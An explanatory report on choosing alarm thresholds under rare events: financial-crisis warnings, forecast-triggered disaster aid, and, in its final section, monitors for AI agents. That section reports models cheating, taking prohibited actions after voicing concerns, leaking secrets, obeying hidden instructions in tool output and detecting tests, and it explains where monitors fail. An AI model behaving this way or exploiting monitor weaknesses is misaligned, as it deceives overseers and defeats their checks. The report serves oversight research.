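The red zone uses only one pair of cutoffs, so Greenwood and colleagues recalculated the alarm for every pair and found the lowest false-alarm rate available at each hit rate. They call the resulting curve the policy possibility frontier. It plots the share of non-crisis years without an alarm against the hit rate, so it is an ROC curve flipped from left to right. With business data alone, catching 80% of crises means accepting a false-alarm rate of 48% and a precision of 21%. At a hit rate of 20%, precision can reach 80%. The area under the curve is 0.74 for business data, 0.75 for household data and 0.77 for the two combined.

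The best point on the frontier depends on the cost of each mistake. For a policymaker who is neutral towards risk, it is where

slope of the frontier = −[*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm]

Here *p* is the probability of a crisis before anyone consults the alarm. At this point on the ROC curve, loosening the alarm slightly would add as much expected cost from false alarms as it would save from missed crises. This condition is the likelihood-ratio form of the cost-loss rule, because the slope of an ROC curve is the likelihood ratio.

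To apply it, Greenwood and colleagues set *p* at 4% and the cost of a crisis at 1.5 years of GDP. The second figure comes from a review by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which found an average loss of 145% of a year's GDP across studies that allow for permanent damage. They then suppose that a forceful response, such as a large increase in the capital banks must hold, would reduce the cost of a coming crisis by 30%, or 45% of a year's GDP. If no crisis was coming, the response would reduce GDP by 1% for two years. A miss is then 22.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

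With these costs, they calculate that the best hit rate is 68%, close to the 64% from acting whenever either sector is in the red zone. Almost never acting, with a hit rate of 10% or less, would be best only if the response reduced the cost of a crisis by less than about 2.2%, which they consider implausibly low. Solving their equation with their published curve gives a best hit rate of 62% and a limit of 2.7%, so their argument still holds.

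The advice to act once the three-year risk exceeds 31% sets the threshold too high, because 31% is the average precision of all the alarms at the chosen setting, and the weakest alarms that justify action carry a lower risk. If a miss is 22.5 times as bad as a false alarm, action is worthwhile above a probability of 1/23.5, or 4.3%. This is barely above the 4% chance that a crisis begins in any given year. If one response protected a country for three years, the relevant base rate would be 12%, and acting all the time would be worthwhile. The assumed ratio therefore supports permanently stronger banks at least as well as waiting for an alarm.

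### Cutoffs chosen with hindsight

A government in 1985 couldn't have used the study's cutoffs, because they depend on data up to 2012. Greenwood and colleagues repeated the test from 1973 onwards with cutoffs based only on the data available in each year. The business red zone then raised the risk of a crisis by 34 percentage points, compared with 38 in the main analysis. For households, the increase was 24 points instead of 30. They also generated 100,000 artificial data sets by resampling blocks of years and recalculated the cutoffs for each one. The bias from using the full sample was negligible.

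The result doesn't depend on the 2008 crisis either. When they ended the analysis in 2000 but kept the original cutoffs, the business result hardly changed and the household result became stronger. When they also recalculated the cutoffs from data before 2000, the results weakened somewhat. The cutoff for growth in business debt fell from 9% of GDP to 6.7%, so the zone included milder booms. If past data contain few extremes, a cutoff at the 80th percentile of those data may be too low.

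Testing many definitions can also produce a good result by luck, but that is less of a concern here because other cutoffs and two other crisis chronologies gave broadly similar results, and the theory is decades older than the data analysis. In developing countries, however, the household alarm was associated with an increase in risk of only 2 points, although the sample contained just 106 country-years.

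### The crises that gave no alarm

Eighteen of the 50 crises came without a warning from either red zone. The yellow zone preceded nine of these, and economic growth was very low or negative after all but two of the nine, so the red zones missed serious crises. Seven of the other nine came soon after an earlier crisis, including Japan's in 1997 and 2001 and those of Austria, Denmark and Portugal in 2011. Credit and asset prices had little time to boom again, and Greenwood and colleagues suggest looking for separate indicators of relapse.

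Without these seven, the yellow zone would have caught 41 of 43 crises. However, the seven were excluded after their outcomes were known. The figure also depends on what counts as a new crisis, since one of the other chronologies treats Europe's troubles in 2008 and 2011 as a single event. In any case, a government that has recently been through a crisis should not take slow credit growth as a sign of safety.

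### A rival based on asset prices

Governments often receive credit data late, but market prices are available almost at once. *Predicting Financial Crises*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Hennig, Iossifov and Varghese (2023), proposes a warning index that uses no credit data. The index rises when share and house prices grow quickly, when the markets for shares, bonds and currencies are unusually calm, and when investors demand little extra interest on governments' foreign-currency debt. It averages these six measures, each expressed as a percentile within the country. The idea is that investors are probably underestimating risk when prices are soaring and markets are calm.

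Hennig and colleagues tested the index on quarterly data from 108 countries between 1995 and 2017, which included 53 crises. Its AUROC six quarters ahead was 0.83, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for three measures of credit growth. When the index was above 80, a crisis followed within three years in 22.7% of cases, against 6.8% overall. In advanced economies, the figures were 29.1% and 9.2%.

These precisions are lower than those of the red zone, but crises were rarer in the IMF sample, so likelihood ratios allow a fairer comparison. An index above 80 has a ratio of about 4, compared with 6.1 for the business red zone and 4.3 for the household one. Hennig and colleagues compared the index with the red zone directly in a smaller sample. They concluded that the index adds information and is the better choice for policymakers whose priority is a high hit rate.

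Nearly half of the crises in the IMF evidence began between 2007 and 2009, so they are far from independent. The index's AUROC falls from 0.83 six quarters ahead to 0.73 at eight, then rises to 0.77 at ten. These swings probably reflect the timing of a few clustered crises, which makes the apparent advantage at six quarters less certain. Since the two alarms use partly different data, using both may be better than choosing one.

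### Would acting have helped?

Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous estimates of how much early action would save or cost, and the 30% reduction in their example is an assumption. Economists also disagree about the right tools. Support is growing for adjusting banks' capital requirements and limits on mortgage lending during booms, but raising interest rates for this purpose remains controversial.

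The study offers one piece of evidence on how much economic harm false alarms do. After red-zone readings that no crisis followed, GDP growth over the next three years was close to normal, about 1.3 percentage points higher than usual for the business zone and 0.9 lower for the household zone. Neither difference was statistically significant. Greenwood and colleagues see this as a hint that false alarms may do little harm. But the comparison measures growth after booms that ended without a crisis, rather than the effect of restraining them. If some of those booms were healthy, restraining them could have reduced growth.

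Greenwood points out that successful efforts to prevent crises make crises harder to predict from the data. If a government restrains a boom and avoids a crisis, the warning counts as a false alarm. The red zone's precision may therefore understate the danger of doing nothing. Stricter capital rules since 2008 and the growth of lending outside banks could also change how often future booms end in crises.

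It is easier to calculate how much a response must achieve to be worthwhile than how much it would actually achieve. Suppose that acting costs 2% of a year's GDP whether or not a crisis comes, and that a crisis costs 150%. In the business red zone, a response that protects a country for three years is worthwhile if it averts at least 3% of the cost of a crisis. A response that protects it for only one year must avert at least 10%, because the chance of a crisis is 13% within one year, compared with 45% within three.

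## Matching actions to warning levels: aid released before a disaster

Under forecast-based financing, also called anticipatory action, an aid agency and its donors agree in advance that a particular forecast will release a set sum of money for specified actions. The forecast level that releases the money is called the trigger. According to the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026), agencies activated such plans 146 times in 54 countries during 2025 and released almost $120 million.

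Donors usually pay after a disaster. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) reports that only about 12% of disaster funding over two decades went to reducing risk beforehand. The 2011 famine in southern Somalia followed 11 months of early warnings, including a specific famine warning three months ahead. The appeal for Somalia had only 47% of the money it requested during several months of urgent warnings, but more than 100% within two months of the declaration of famine.

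One reason for the delay is that officials may be blamed for spending money on a flood that never comes. Aid workers call this acting in vain. The share of actions taken in vain is the false-alarm ratio, or one minus precision.

### The Uganda flood pilot

In *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action*, Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2016) designed a trigger for humanitarian action by the Uganda Red Cross Society in a swampy region in the country's north-east. The forecasts came from the Global Flood Awareness System, which runs a river model with 51 slightly different weather forecasts and takes the share of runs that produce a flood as the flood's probability.

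The team first decided how much water does damage, which they called the danger level. The river through two of the three project areas had no gauge, so they compared the model's estimates of its flow from 2009 to 2014 with flood reports in aid records and newspapers. They chose the 95th percentile of daily flow. The estimated flow passed this level in 2010, 2011 and 2012, which all had reported floods, and in none of the other three years. A level below the 93rd percentile would have included years without disasters, and the flow passed the 99th in very few years.

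Red Cross staff then chose actions, after consulting residents and local officials:

| Action | Days needed to complete it | Days of benefit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hand out jerry cans, soap and chlorine tablets | 4 | 30 |
| Dig trenches around homes to divert water | 4 | 90 |
| Bag food and move it to storage on high ground | 7 | 30 |

The times assume that staff buy supplies and train volunteers at the start of the flood season. The disaster managers also estimated how many times out of ten they would be willing to take each action in vain, and agreed on about five for these three actions. They dropped evacuation because about a quarter of the managers would not accept evacuating people in vain even once.

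How long an action's benefit lasts affects what counts as acting in vain. If a flood comes 20 days after staff hand out a 30-day supply of chlorine tablets, the tablets are still useful, so the team counted a hit. They also assumed that nobody would repeat an action while its benefit lasted. Counting this way makes sense, but it also raises the success rate of random guesses, which a trigger must beat to have skill. By definition, only about 5% of days are above the danger level. If those days came in four spells of 25 days in a 2,014-day record, an action with a 30-day benefit, begun on a random day, would overlap with a flood about 11% of the time. With a 90-day benefit, it would do so about 23% of the time.

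The team tested the forecasts against the region's only gauge, which is on a different river. To check how much the short record could mislead them, they resampled it 10,000 times in blocks of 60 days. With a trigger at a forecast probability of 30%, more than half of the actions were in vain in 24% of the resampled records. The share was 19% with a trigger at 50%, and 18% with a trigger at 70%. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues conclude that the system would probably stay within the managers' limit. However, raising the trigger from 30% to 70% hardly reduced the risk, so the record was probably too short to show which trigger was better. The test also can't show how well the forecasts work on the river without a gauge.

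The last step was to write the trigger into standard operating procedures, which list the forecast, the action, its cost and the person responsible. The German Red Cross set aside €100,000 for Uganda. In November 2015 a forecast reached the trigger, and the Red Cross handed out water purification tablets, soap, shovels and storage bags. Flooding was then reported in one of the project areas. This was the first time the local branch had used a preparedness fund before any reports of flooding.

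### How much acting in vain is acceptable

The managers gave the same 50% limit for chlorine tablets and trenches. If the limit applied to each alarm separately, it would mean that handing out soap before a flood that never comes is as bad as failing to hand it out before a real flood. That is hard to believe, and Coughlan de Perez and colleagues point out that people often answer "50%" when they are unsure.

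British emergency responders set an even stricter limit in a trial of rainfall alerts. They said that if fewer than 70% of alerts proved correct, they could do no more than raise awareness. Using 70% as a probability threshold implies treating a miss as less than half as bad as a false alarm. In the areas studied, flooding followed only 9 of 36 advisories, the lowest level of alert.

In their 2015 paper, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues propose a test based on costs. Suppose that a trigger leads to *a* actions before disasters and *b* actions in vain. Acting costs *C* and averts a loss of *L*. Acting in vain costs an extra Δ*C*, which may include returning goods to a warehouse or harm to the agency's reputation. Using the trigger is better than never acting if

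*aL* > (*a* + *b*)*C* + *b*Δ*C*

Missed disasters don't appear because they cost the same either way. Dividing by the number of actions and rearranging gives the lowest acceptable precision:

*a*/(*a* + *b*) > (*C* + Δ*C*)/(*L* + Δ*C*)

Without the extra cost, the right-hand side is the ordinary cost-loss ratio.

A trigger that passes this test isn't necessarily the best one available. *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions* (Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues) therefore uses the value of acting on a forecast to choose among triggers. These can differ in the size of the hazard, its probability and the lead time. The method also allows for losses that occur despite the action. *Playing the long game* (MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd, 2021) adds a comparison with acting every time, since a good trigger should do better than that too.

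Even a good trigger can take years to show a benefit. MacLeod and colleagues simulated an agency making yearly decisions from a seasonal forecast, and found that more than a decade could pass before the forecast reliably saved money. Suppose drought comes in one year out of five, the forecast predicts half of all droughts, and half of its alarms are false. A useful alarm then comes in 10% of years, so there is a 35% chance of going ten years without one. They add that humanitarian agencies have rarely applied the formal method in full. Likely reasons include institutional inertia and a lack of information about forecast skill, costs and losses.

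### Two actions on the 10,000 cases

Suppose that each case in the invented data is one week in a flood-prone district, so that floods come in 200 of the 10,000 weeks. An aid agency can hand out water kits, move families to shelters, or do both:

| | Water kits | Shelters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | €2,000 | €30,000 |
| Loss averted if a flood comes | €40,000 | €100,000 |
| Extra cost of acting in vain | None | €10,000 |
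| Lowest chance of a flood that justifies acting | 5% | 36% |

If the benefits of the two actions simply add up, the net savings over all 10,000 weeks are:

| Act on | Share of actions in vain | Net saving from kits | Net saving from shelters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 50% | €1.8 million | **€1.5 million** |
| Top 500 | 82% | **€2.6 million** | −€10.1 million |
| Top 4,000 | 97% | −€2.8 million | −€145.7 million |

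The best plan is to hand out kits in the top 500 weeks and open shelters in the top 100, which saves a net €4.1 million. A single trigger for both actions would save €3.3 million if set at the top 100 weeks and lose €7.5 million if set at the top 500. A rule against acting in vain more than half the time would limit kits to the top 100 weeks and reduce the net saving by €0.8 million.

Donors have to be ready for the waste. The best plan spends €4.5 million, of which €2.8 million goes on acting in vain.

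The extra cost of acting in vain can rule out an action. If a needless evacuation cost an extra €50,000, perhaps because people would be less willing to leave next time, shelters would be worthwhile only if the chance of a flood were at least 53%, and no band reaches that. The Ugandan managers who refused to evacuate in vain may have been making a similar judgement.

As with the red zone for financial crises, acting on every alarm can save money overall even if acting on the weakest ones loses money. Opening the shelters in the top 150 weeks instead of the top 100 would protect people from about 5 more floods but cause 45 more unnecessary evacuations. The net saving would fall from €1.5 million to €50,000, which is still better than never acting.

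### Preparing early and deciding late

Forecasts usually improve as the event approaches, but some actions take too long to leave until the last moment. Agencies can split such an action into a cheap preparatory step and an expensive final one. Suppose the invented predictor shows only whether a case is in the top 500 a week ahead, but shows whether it is in the top 100 two days ahead. Two days is enough time to move families, but not to find buildings and work out who needs transport. Opening shelters saves an average of €15,000 per top-100 case, and one in five of the top 500 cases is in the top 100. Preparing a week ahead is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than €3,000 per case, even though four out of five preparations lead to no evacuation.

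The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) uses a two-stage trigger for floods in Nepal. The first stage releases a small percentage of the money for readiness, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability*. Preparation can begin even earlier, based on a seasonal forecast. In 2008 the Red Cross in West Africa bought relief supplies after a forecast of above-normal rainfall. When floods came, supplies were available in about 2 days instead of 40.

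Some preparation happens without any forecast. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) allocated about 200,000 Swiss francs to a flood plan for western Nepal: 71,592 francs for readiness, 57,252 for stocks of relief goods and 71,038 for action after the trigger. Readiness and stocks make up nearly two thirds of the budget, and they are paid for whether or not the trigger is ever reached.

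### Speed, and how recent triggers have worked

A binding plan lets people act on a warning without first arguing about what to do. Scott explains in *The future of Anticipatory Action* that CERF makes its triggers as automatic as possible to guard against political interference and people's tendency to "wait and see". Before one monsoon flood in Bangladesh, CERF released money within hours of the trigger, and its partners helped about 220,000 people within five days, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. The British responders were still working out their internal plans during the trial of rainfall alerts. Although 86% of them called the alerts useful, only 59% took any action in response to the advisories.

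Aid can still arrive late. Scott notes that the floods covered by CERF's plans in Nepal and Bangladesh leave only three to five days to act. In one case in Nepal, aid arrived about two weeks after the peak, which was sooner than normal aid but probably too late to count as anticipatory.

IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) examines small, simplified plans for releasing aid before a disaster. IFRC had approved 21 of these plans by June 2025, and national Red Cross societies had activated five. The expected hazard followed three of the activations: a cold wave in Kazakhstan, floods in Nigeria and a heatwave in Greece. Two of these three activations came much closer to the event than planned. The other two activations were for floods in Nepal and Djibouti that did not occur. Precision, the share of activations followed by the hazard, was therefore 60%, but with only five cases the 95% confidence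 interval is 23% to 88%.

In Djibouti, the forecast reached the trigger on 14 November 2023, and the Red Crescent notified IFRC's fund the next day. The money arrived a week later, when the planned work was almost over. The Red Crescent had started on time only because it could use its own funds. In Greece, the Red Cross began work two days after activating its plan in June 2024. It worked for the planned five days, then extended its work because the heatwave lasted about ten.

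There is some evidence that early aid helps when a flood does come. Evaluations in Nepal and Bangladesh by the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) and the World Bank found that anticipatory aid improved people's food security and mental health after floods. But WFP warns that aid sent before an event can be less accurately targeted, because nobody can yet be sure which households will need it most.

Reports on individual activations often focus on how many people received aid. WFP's *Coordinated Anticipatory Action for Flood Emergency in Nepal 2024* (2025) reports over 64,000 for severe floods in eastern Nepal, and the Anticipation Hub (2025) gives roughly 350,000 for an activation in Nigeria in September 2025. These figures show the size of a response, but to judge a trigger, an agency also needs to count the activations that were not followed by a disaster and the disasters that struck without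 an activation.

Pakistan had such a disaster in September 2025. The Pakistan Red Crescent had a simplified plan for the Kabul River basin and monitored it throughout the monsoon, but the river never reached the trigger. Much of the damage in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province came from cloudbursts and flash floods outside the areas the plan covered. The triggers of a larger plan for other rivers were met on 29 and 31 August, but IFRC hadn't yet given that plan final approval, so IFRC's fund couldn't pay. The German Red Cross and the German foreign ministry paid instead.

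### Room for judgement

If a trigger is binding, officials can't act on information that was left out of the plan. The Anticipation Hub notes that some organisations therefore rely on expert judgement, and others combine it with fixed thresholds. In 2022 CERF tested a "stop mechanism" in Nepal and Bangladesh. After a forecast reaches the trigger, UN officials in the country must confirm that the plan should go ahead. Scott reports that this prevented one false alarm in Nepal, where the water quickly went down, and saved the money for a much bigger flood later. Some agencies would also like a "go mechanism", which would let a chosen group release the money when the forecast hasn't reached the trigger. Others fear that so much discretion would erase the difference between anticipatory action and ordinary aid.

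The case for a go mechanism is stronger where the trigger is unreliable. The Colombian Red Cross's plan for people displaced by armed conflict uses triggers that include official documents such as committee minutes. IFRC reports that armed groups sometimes cause these documents to be delayed or suppressed, so the trigger may fail when people most need aid.

The value of a veto depends on the action. In the invented example, cancelling a needless evacuation saves €40,000, while cancelling a useful one loses €70,000. A veto is worthwhile if officials cancel at least two needless evacuations for every useful one. Half of the evacuations are needless, so cancelling at random would give a ratio of one to one, and officials need to do only moderately better. Cancelling a needless delivery of water kits saves just €2,000, while cancelling a useful one loses €38,000. Officials would have to cancel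 more than 19 needless deliveries for every useful one, compared with fewer than 5 at random. It makes sense to let the kits go out automatically and require confirmation only for evacuations.

The opposite is true for a go mechanism. Outside the top 500 cases, the chance of a flood is 1.16%. Local information would justify handing out kits if it were about 4.5 times as common before floods as at other times, but it would have to be almost 50 times as common to justify opening the shelters. A report of rising water from a village upstream might be enough for the kits but not for the shelters.

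Scott argues that any such discretion needs rules to prevent misuse. The IFRC's review recommends making clear whether anyone can activate a plan when the forecast hasn't reached the formal trigger, who has that authority, and what information they must have.

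## Alarms on AI agents when failures are rare

In the invented flood district, floods came in 2% of weeks. An AI agent in everyday use may go seriously wrong much less often, and a company may have millions of runs to watch. A run is everything an agent does on one task, usually a series of steps such as reading a file or executing a command. When failures are this rare, even a monitor with a high hit rate can produce mostly false alarms.

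### What monitors read and how they produce a score

A monitor can read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or its activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The monitor is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, then decides whether to block the next command. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the monitor to approve something dangerous. When the developers left in these explanations and the output of earlier commands, the monitor got worse at catching actions the user hadn't authorised.

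To find test runs in which a model broke the rules, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a monitor that reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, but stated concerns about an action are weak evidence that the agent will behave well. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway.

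A language model can give its verdict as a yes or no, a rating, or a probability, but a threshold is only useful if the scores vary. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) asked a model to rate 660 customer-service runs from 0 to 100 for how likely they were to have failed. It rated 640 runs 100 and the other 20 zero. Naagarajan and Streif then used the probability the model assigned to a verdict of failure, which produced 642 different values but ranked the runs no better than chance. Success depended on the final state of a database, which the transcript often didn't show.

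Monitors that read activations are usually probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, with weights learned from labelled examples. Naagarajan and Streif instead built a detector that needs no examples of failure. They recorded the activations before each step of successful runs, and calculated the average *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of each one. If a new step has *d* activations *h*₁ to *h*_*d*, its score is

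√[(1/*d*) Σ ((*hᵢ* − *μᵢ*)/*σᵢ*)²]

A step's score measures how far the step is from normal. A run's score is that of its most abnormal step. The full detector also checks for error messages and unusual text.

### Precision at realistic failure rates

If *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

precision = *Hb* / [*Hb* + *F*(1 − *b*)]

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on generated runs of coding agents, half of which included a violation such as leaking data or deleting a database. A language model that judged each step flagged 95.4% of the 108 bad runs and 5.6% of the 108 clean ones. A set of 847 text-matching rules flagged 86.1% of the bad runs and 77.8% of the clean ones. The table below applies the formula to these monitors and to Naagarajan and Streif's detector at two thresholds.

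| Monitor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision if 8.1% of runs fail | If 5% fail | If 1% fail | If 0.1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepShield, language model | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% | 47% | 15% | 1.7% |
| StepShield, text-matching rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 8.9% | 5.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Failure detector, looser threshold | 63.2% | 10% | 36% | 25% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Failure detector, stricter threshold | 57.6% | 5% | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1.1% |

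In StepShield's larger collection of 7,935 runs, 8.1% were bad. The failure detector's precision on its own test data was about 98%, but only because 144 of the 165 runs in that data had failed. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human reviewers, not replace them.

These precisions are rough because they depend on false-alarm rates measured on few clean runs. StepShield's 5.6% rate comes from false alarms on 6 of 108 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6% to 11.6%. If 1% of runs fail, precision could be from 8% to 27%. The failure detector's test data included only 21 successful runs, so a 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to about one run.

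### Why the top of the score range matters most

When failures are rare, the number of false alarms is close to the false-alarm rate, *F*, times the total number of runs. A company with a million runs and enough reviewers for 1,000 of them needs a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. It can use only the very start of the ROC curve, where the monitor flags only the runs with the highest scores.

An alarm's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is to sound when an agent is failing than when it isn't. For half of all alarms to be real, this ratio must equal the odds against failure, which are 99 to 1 at a 1% failure rate and 999 to 1 at 0.1%. The StepShield language model has a ratio of 17, well below both. At a 0.1% failure rate, even a monitor that catches every failure would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half its alarms to be real.

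The invented predictor illustrates the advantage of being accurate among the top-ranked cases. If events fell to 0.1% of cases, an alarm on its top 100 would have a precision of 4.7%, compared with 1.1% for its top 500. The "even" predictor has the same AUROC of 0.71, but its precision in the top 100 would be only 0.6%. It therefore makes sense to compare monitors by their hit rates at the same very low false-alarm rate.

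*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a more extreme case. A probe predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, and it ranked individual attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.92. Gao then grouped the attempts into cases of ten and set a threshold meant to raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases. At this threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed.

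AUROC can fall even when a probe improves at the threshold being used. In another of Gao's tests, a probe predicted whether a model would refuse a request. Training it to do well at false-alarm rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate, its hit rate rose from 78% to 81% and its actual false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao treats this result as exploratory, and a similar attempt aimed at 5% reduced the hit rate from 72% to 57%.

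Low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. Suppose an analyst sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent clean runs. The chance that the true false-alarm rate is above *α* is then (1 − *α*)^*m*. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the analyst needs 59 clean runs. A limit of 1% requires 299, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent groups of clean runs, so Gao set no threshold.

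This guarantee holds only if future runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In the test with hidden instructions, three of the monitors flagged 19% to 20% of cases, although their thresholds were meant to flag at most 10%.

### Alarms across the steps of a run

Many monitors score every step, so a long run has many chances to set off a false alarm. If each step has a false-alarm rate of *p* and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 5% per step, the chance is 40% after 10 steps and 64% after 20.

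Real alarms tend to cluster in the same runs. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, gave one agent a secret, such as an access token, and had a second agent ask for it for up to 20 rounds. A probe read the first agent's activations just before that agent wrote each output. Raghav set the probe's threshold to flag 5% of steps in runs where nobody asked for the secret. In new runs where the second agent kept asking, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks and flagged 5.5% of steps in the runs without a leak.

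Those runs had a median of 23 scored steps. If each step had an independent 5% chance of an alarm, about 69% of the runs would have had at least one, but only 59% did. Clustering therefore reduces the number of runs with an alarm, but it also makes several alarms in one run weaker evidence than the same number of independent alarms.

About 24% of the flagged steps were real leaks, in a setting where another agent kept asking for the secret and 2.1% of steps leaked it. If only 0.1% of steps leaked it, about 1.5% of flagged steps would be real leaks. The probe also flagged nearly every disclosure made immediately after the agent had read the secret, even when the rules allowed sharing it, so many of its alarms in ordinary use could be about permitted behaviour.

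An alarm can have a fairly loose threshold if it sends one step to a reviewer, but it needs a much stricter one if it halts the whole run. When Raghav raised the threshold until only about 5% of runs without a leak set off an alarm, the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaking runs. Raghav chose that threshold using the test runs, but a threshold chosen using the training runs would have halted 29% of the new runs without a leak.

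Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code avoids much of this problem by blocking only the flagged action instead of ending the session. Its false-alarm rate is 0.4% per action, so if false alarms were independent, about a third of sessions with 100 checked actions would have at least one. Ending all of those sessions would make the agent frustrating to use. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent is told why and looks for a safer approach. The user takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that at one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block.

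Three blocks in a row are a good reason to ask the user, but they don't prove that the agent is misbehaving. Three false blocks would be extremely unlikely if they were independent, but an agent often retries something similar, which can set off the same false alarm again.

### The same alarm on different models

An alarm is more likely to be false when the model seldom misbehaves. The next table compares four hypothetical models with very different rates of cheating on their tasks. Each calculation uses StepShield's hit rate of 95.4% and false-alarm rate of 5.6%, on the assumption that they are the same for every model.

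| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Chance of cheating after an alarm | Chance of cheating without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5% | 8% | 0.02% |
| Model B | 4% | 42% | 0.2% |
| Model C | 20% | 81% | 1.2% |
| Model D | 60% | 96% | 6.8% |

Most alarms on Model A would be false, while almost all alarms on Model D would be real. Even without an alarm, a Model D run would be more likely to involve cheating than an average Model B run. A company that switched models but kept the same threshold might therefore need to respond to alarms differently.

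A real monitor may also work better on some models than others. Cheating rates measured in tests may not hold in ordinary work, partly because some models detect signs that they are being tested.

Estimating a model's base rate is itself difficult, because a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5.6% would flag 5.6% of runs even if the model never cheated. If both error rates are known, the base rate is

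*b* = (share of runs flagged − *F*) / (*H* − *F*)

With StepShield's rates, a model with alarms on 10% of its runs would fail in about 4.9%. When failures are rare, a small error in *F* can make this estimate very inaccurate, so people need to check the flagged runs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used human reviewers to confirm each case of successful cheating that its automated tool found. This removes false alarms but doesn't find missed cases. AISI describes its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases.

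### Two-stage checks

A second check can raise precision without carefully examining every run. Suppose that 1,000 of a million runs are failures. A quick screen has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A careful check, with rates of 90% and 2%, then examines only the runs that the screen flagged.

| | Failures flagged | Clean runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap screen alone | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
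| Careful check alone, on every run | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| Screen, then careful check | 810 | 999 | 45% |

The careful check has to examine only about 5% of the runs, but the hit rate falls from 90% to 81% because each stage misses some failures.

The increase to 45% holds if the two monitors' errors are independent, so that the careful check wrongly flags 2% of the screen's false alarms, the same rate as for other clean runs. In practice, the monitors may tend to wrongly flag the same runs. The next table varies this overlap while keeping the 810 hits fixed.

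| Share of the screen's false alarms that the careful check also flags | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 999 | 45% |
| 10% | 4,995 | 14% |
| 40% (the most possible) | 19,980 | 3.9% |

If both checks miss the same 100 failures, the other 900 trigger both alarms, and the hit rate when both are required rises to 90%. But acting when either check raises an alarm would then also catch only 900 failures, compared with 990 if the misses were independent.

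Two checks are more likely to make different errors if they use different information. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tested monitors that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On attempts to get such help, the scores of a probe and a language-model classifier were less correlated than the scores of two language-model classifiers. At the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, a probe and a classifier together stopped more harmful answers than either did alone. However, the correlations were measured on attempted attacks, so they don't show how often both would raise false alarms on the same innocent conversations.

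*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that combining a probe with a language model improved performance, even when the language model alone did worse than the probe. The system sends the language model the cases where the probe's prediction is least certain, rather than those with the highest scores. When failures are rare, these can be the same cases if the probabilities are accurate. The top 100 cases in the invented data have a 50% event rate, so they are both the most dangerous and the most uncertain.

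A second stage doesn't always help. Raghav halted a run only when both the probe and a text monitor reading the same input raised an alarm. With the same limit on runs halted needlessly, the best pair caught 9 of the 38 leaking runs, compared with 10 for the probe alone. At such strict thresholds, the text monitor missed most leaks. Raghav suggests sending alarms to a person, a check on the drafted reply, or another reviewer with different information.

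StepShield included a two-stage monitor that applied text-matching rules first and used a language model only when the rules gave an uncertain result. It did worse than the language model alone. Its hit rate was 76% and its false-alarm rate 44%, because the rules could raise an alarm without confirmation. A screen that takes little compute but raises many false alarms should therefore only pass cases to the next stage, not make the final decision.

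### Monitors in production

Cunningham and colleagues tested a two-stage system on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without letting it block anything. A probe checked every conversation as the model wrote its answer and sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a language-model classifier. The final score weighted the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests, fewer than one in a hundred of those the probe passed on. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers had refused 0.38%.

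Adding the probe cut the system's computing to about an eighth of what a previous two-stage version used. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1%. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes similar designs and cites a 2025 study in which a probe backed by a language model achieved most of the language model's performance with little more computing than the probe alone.

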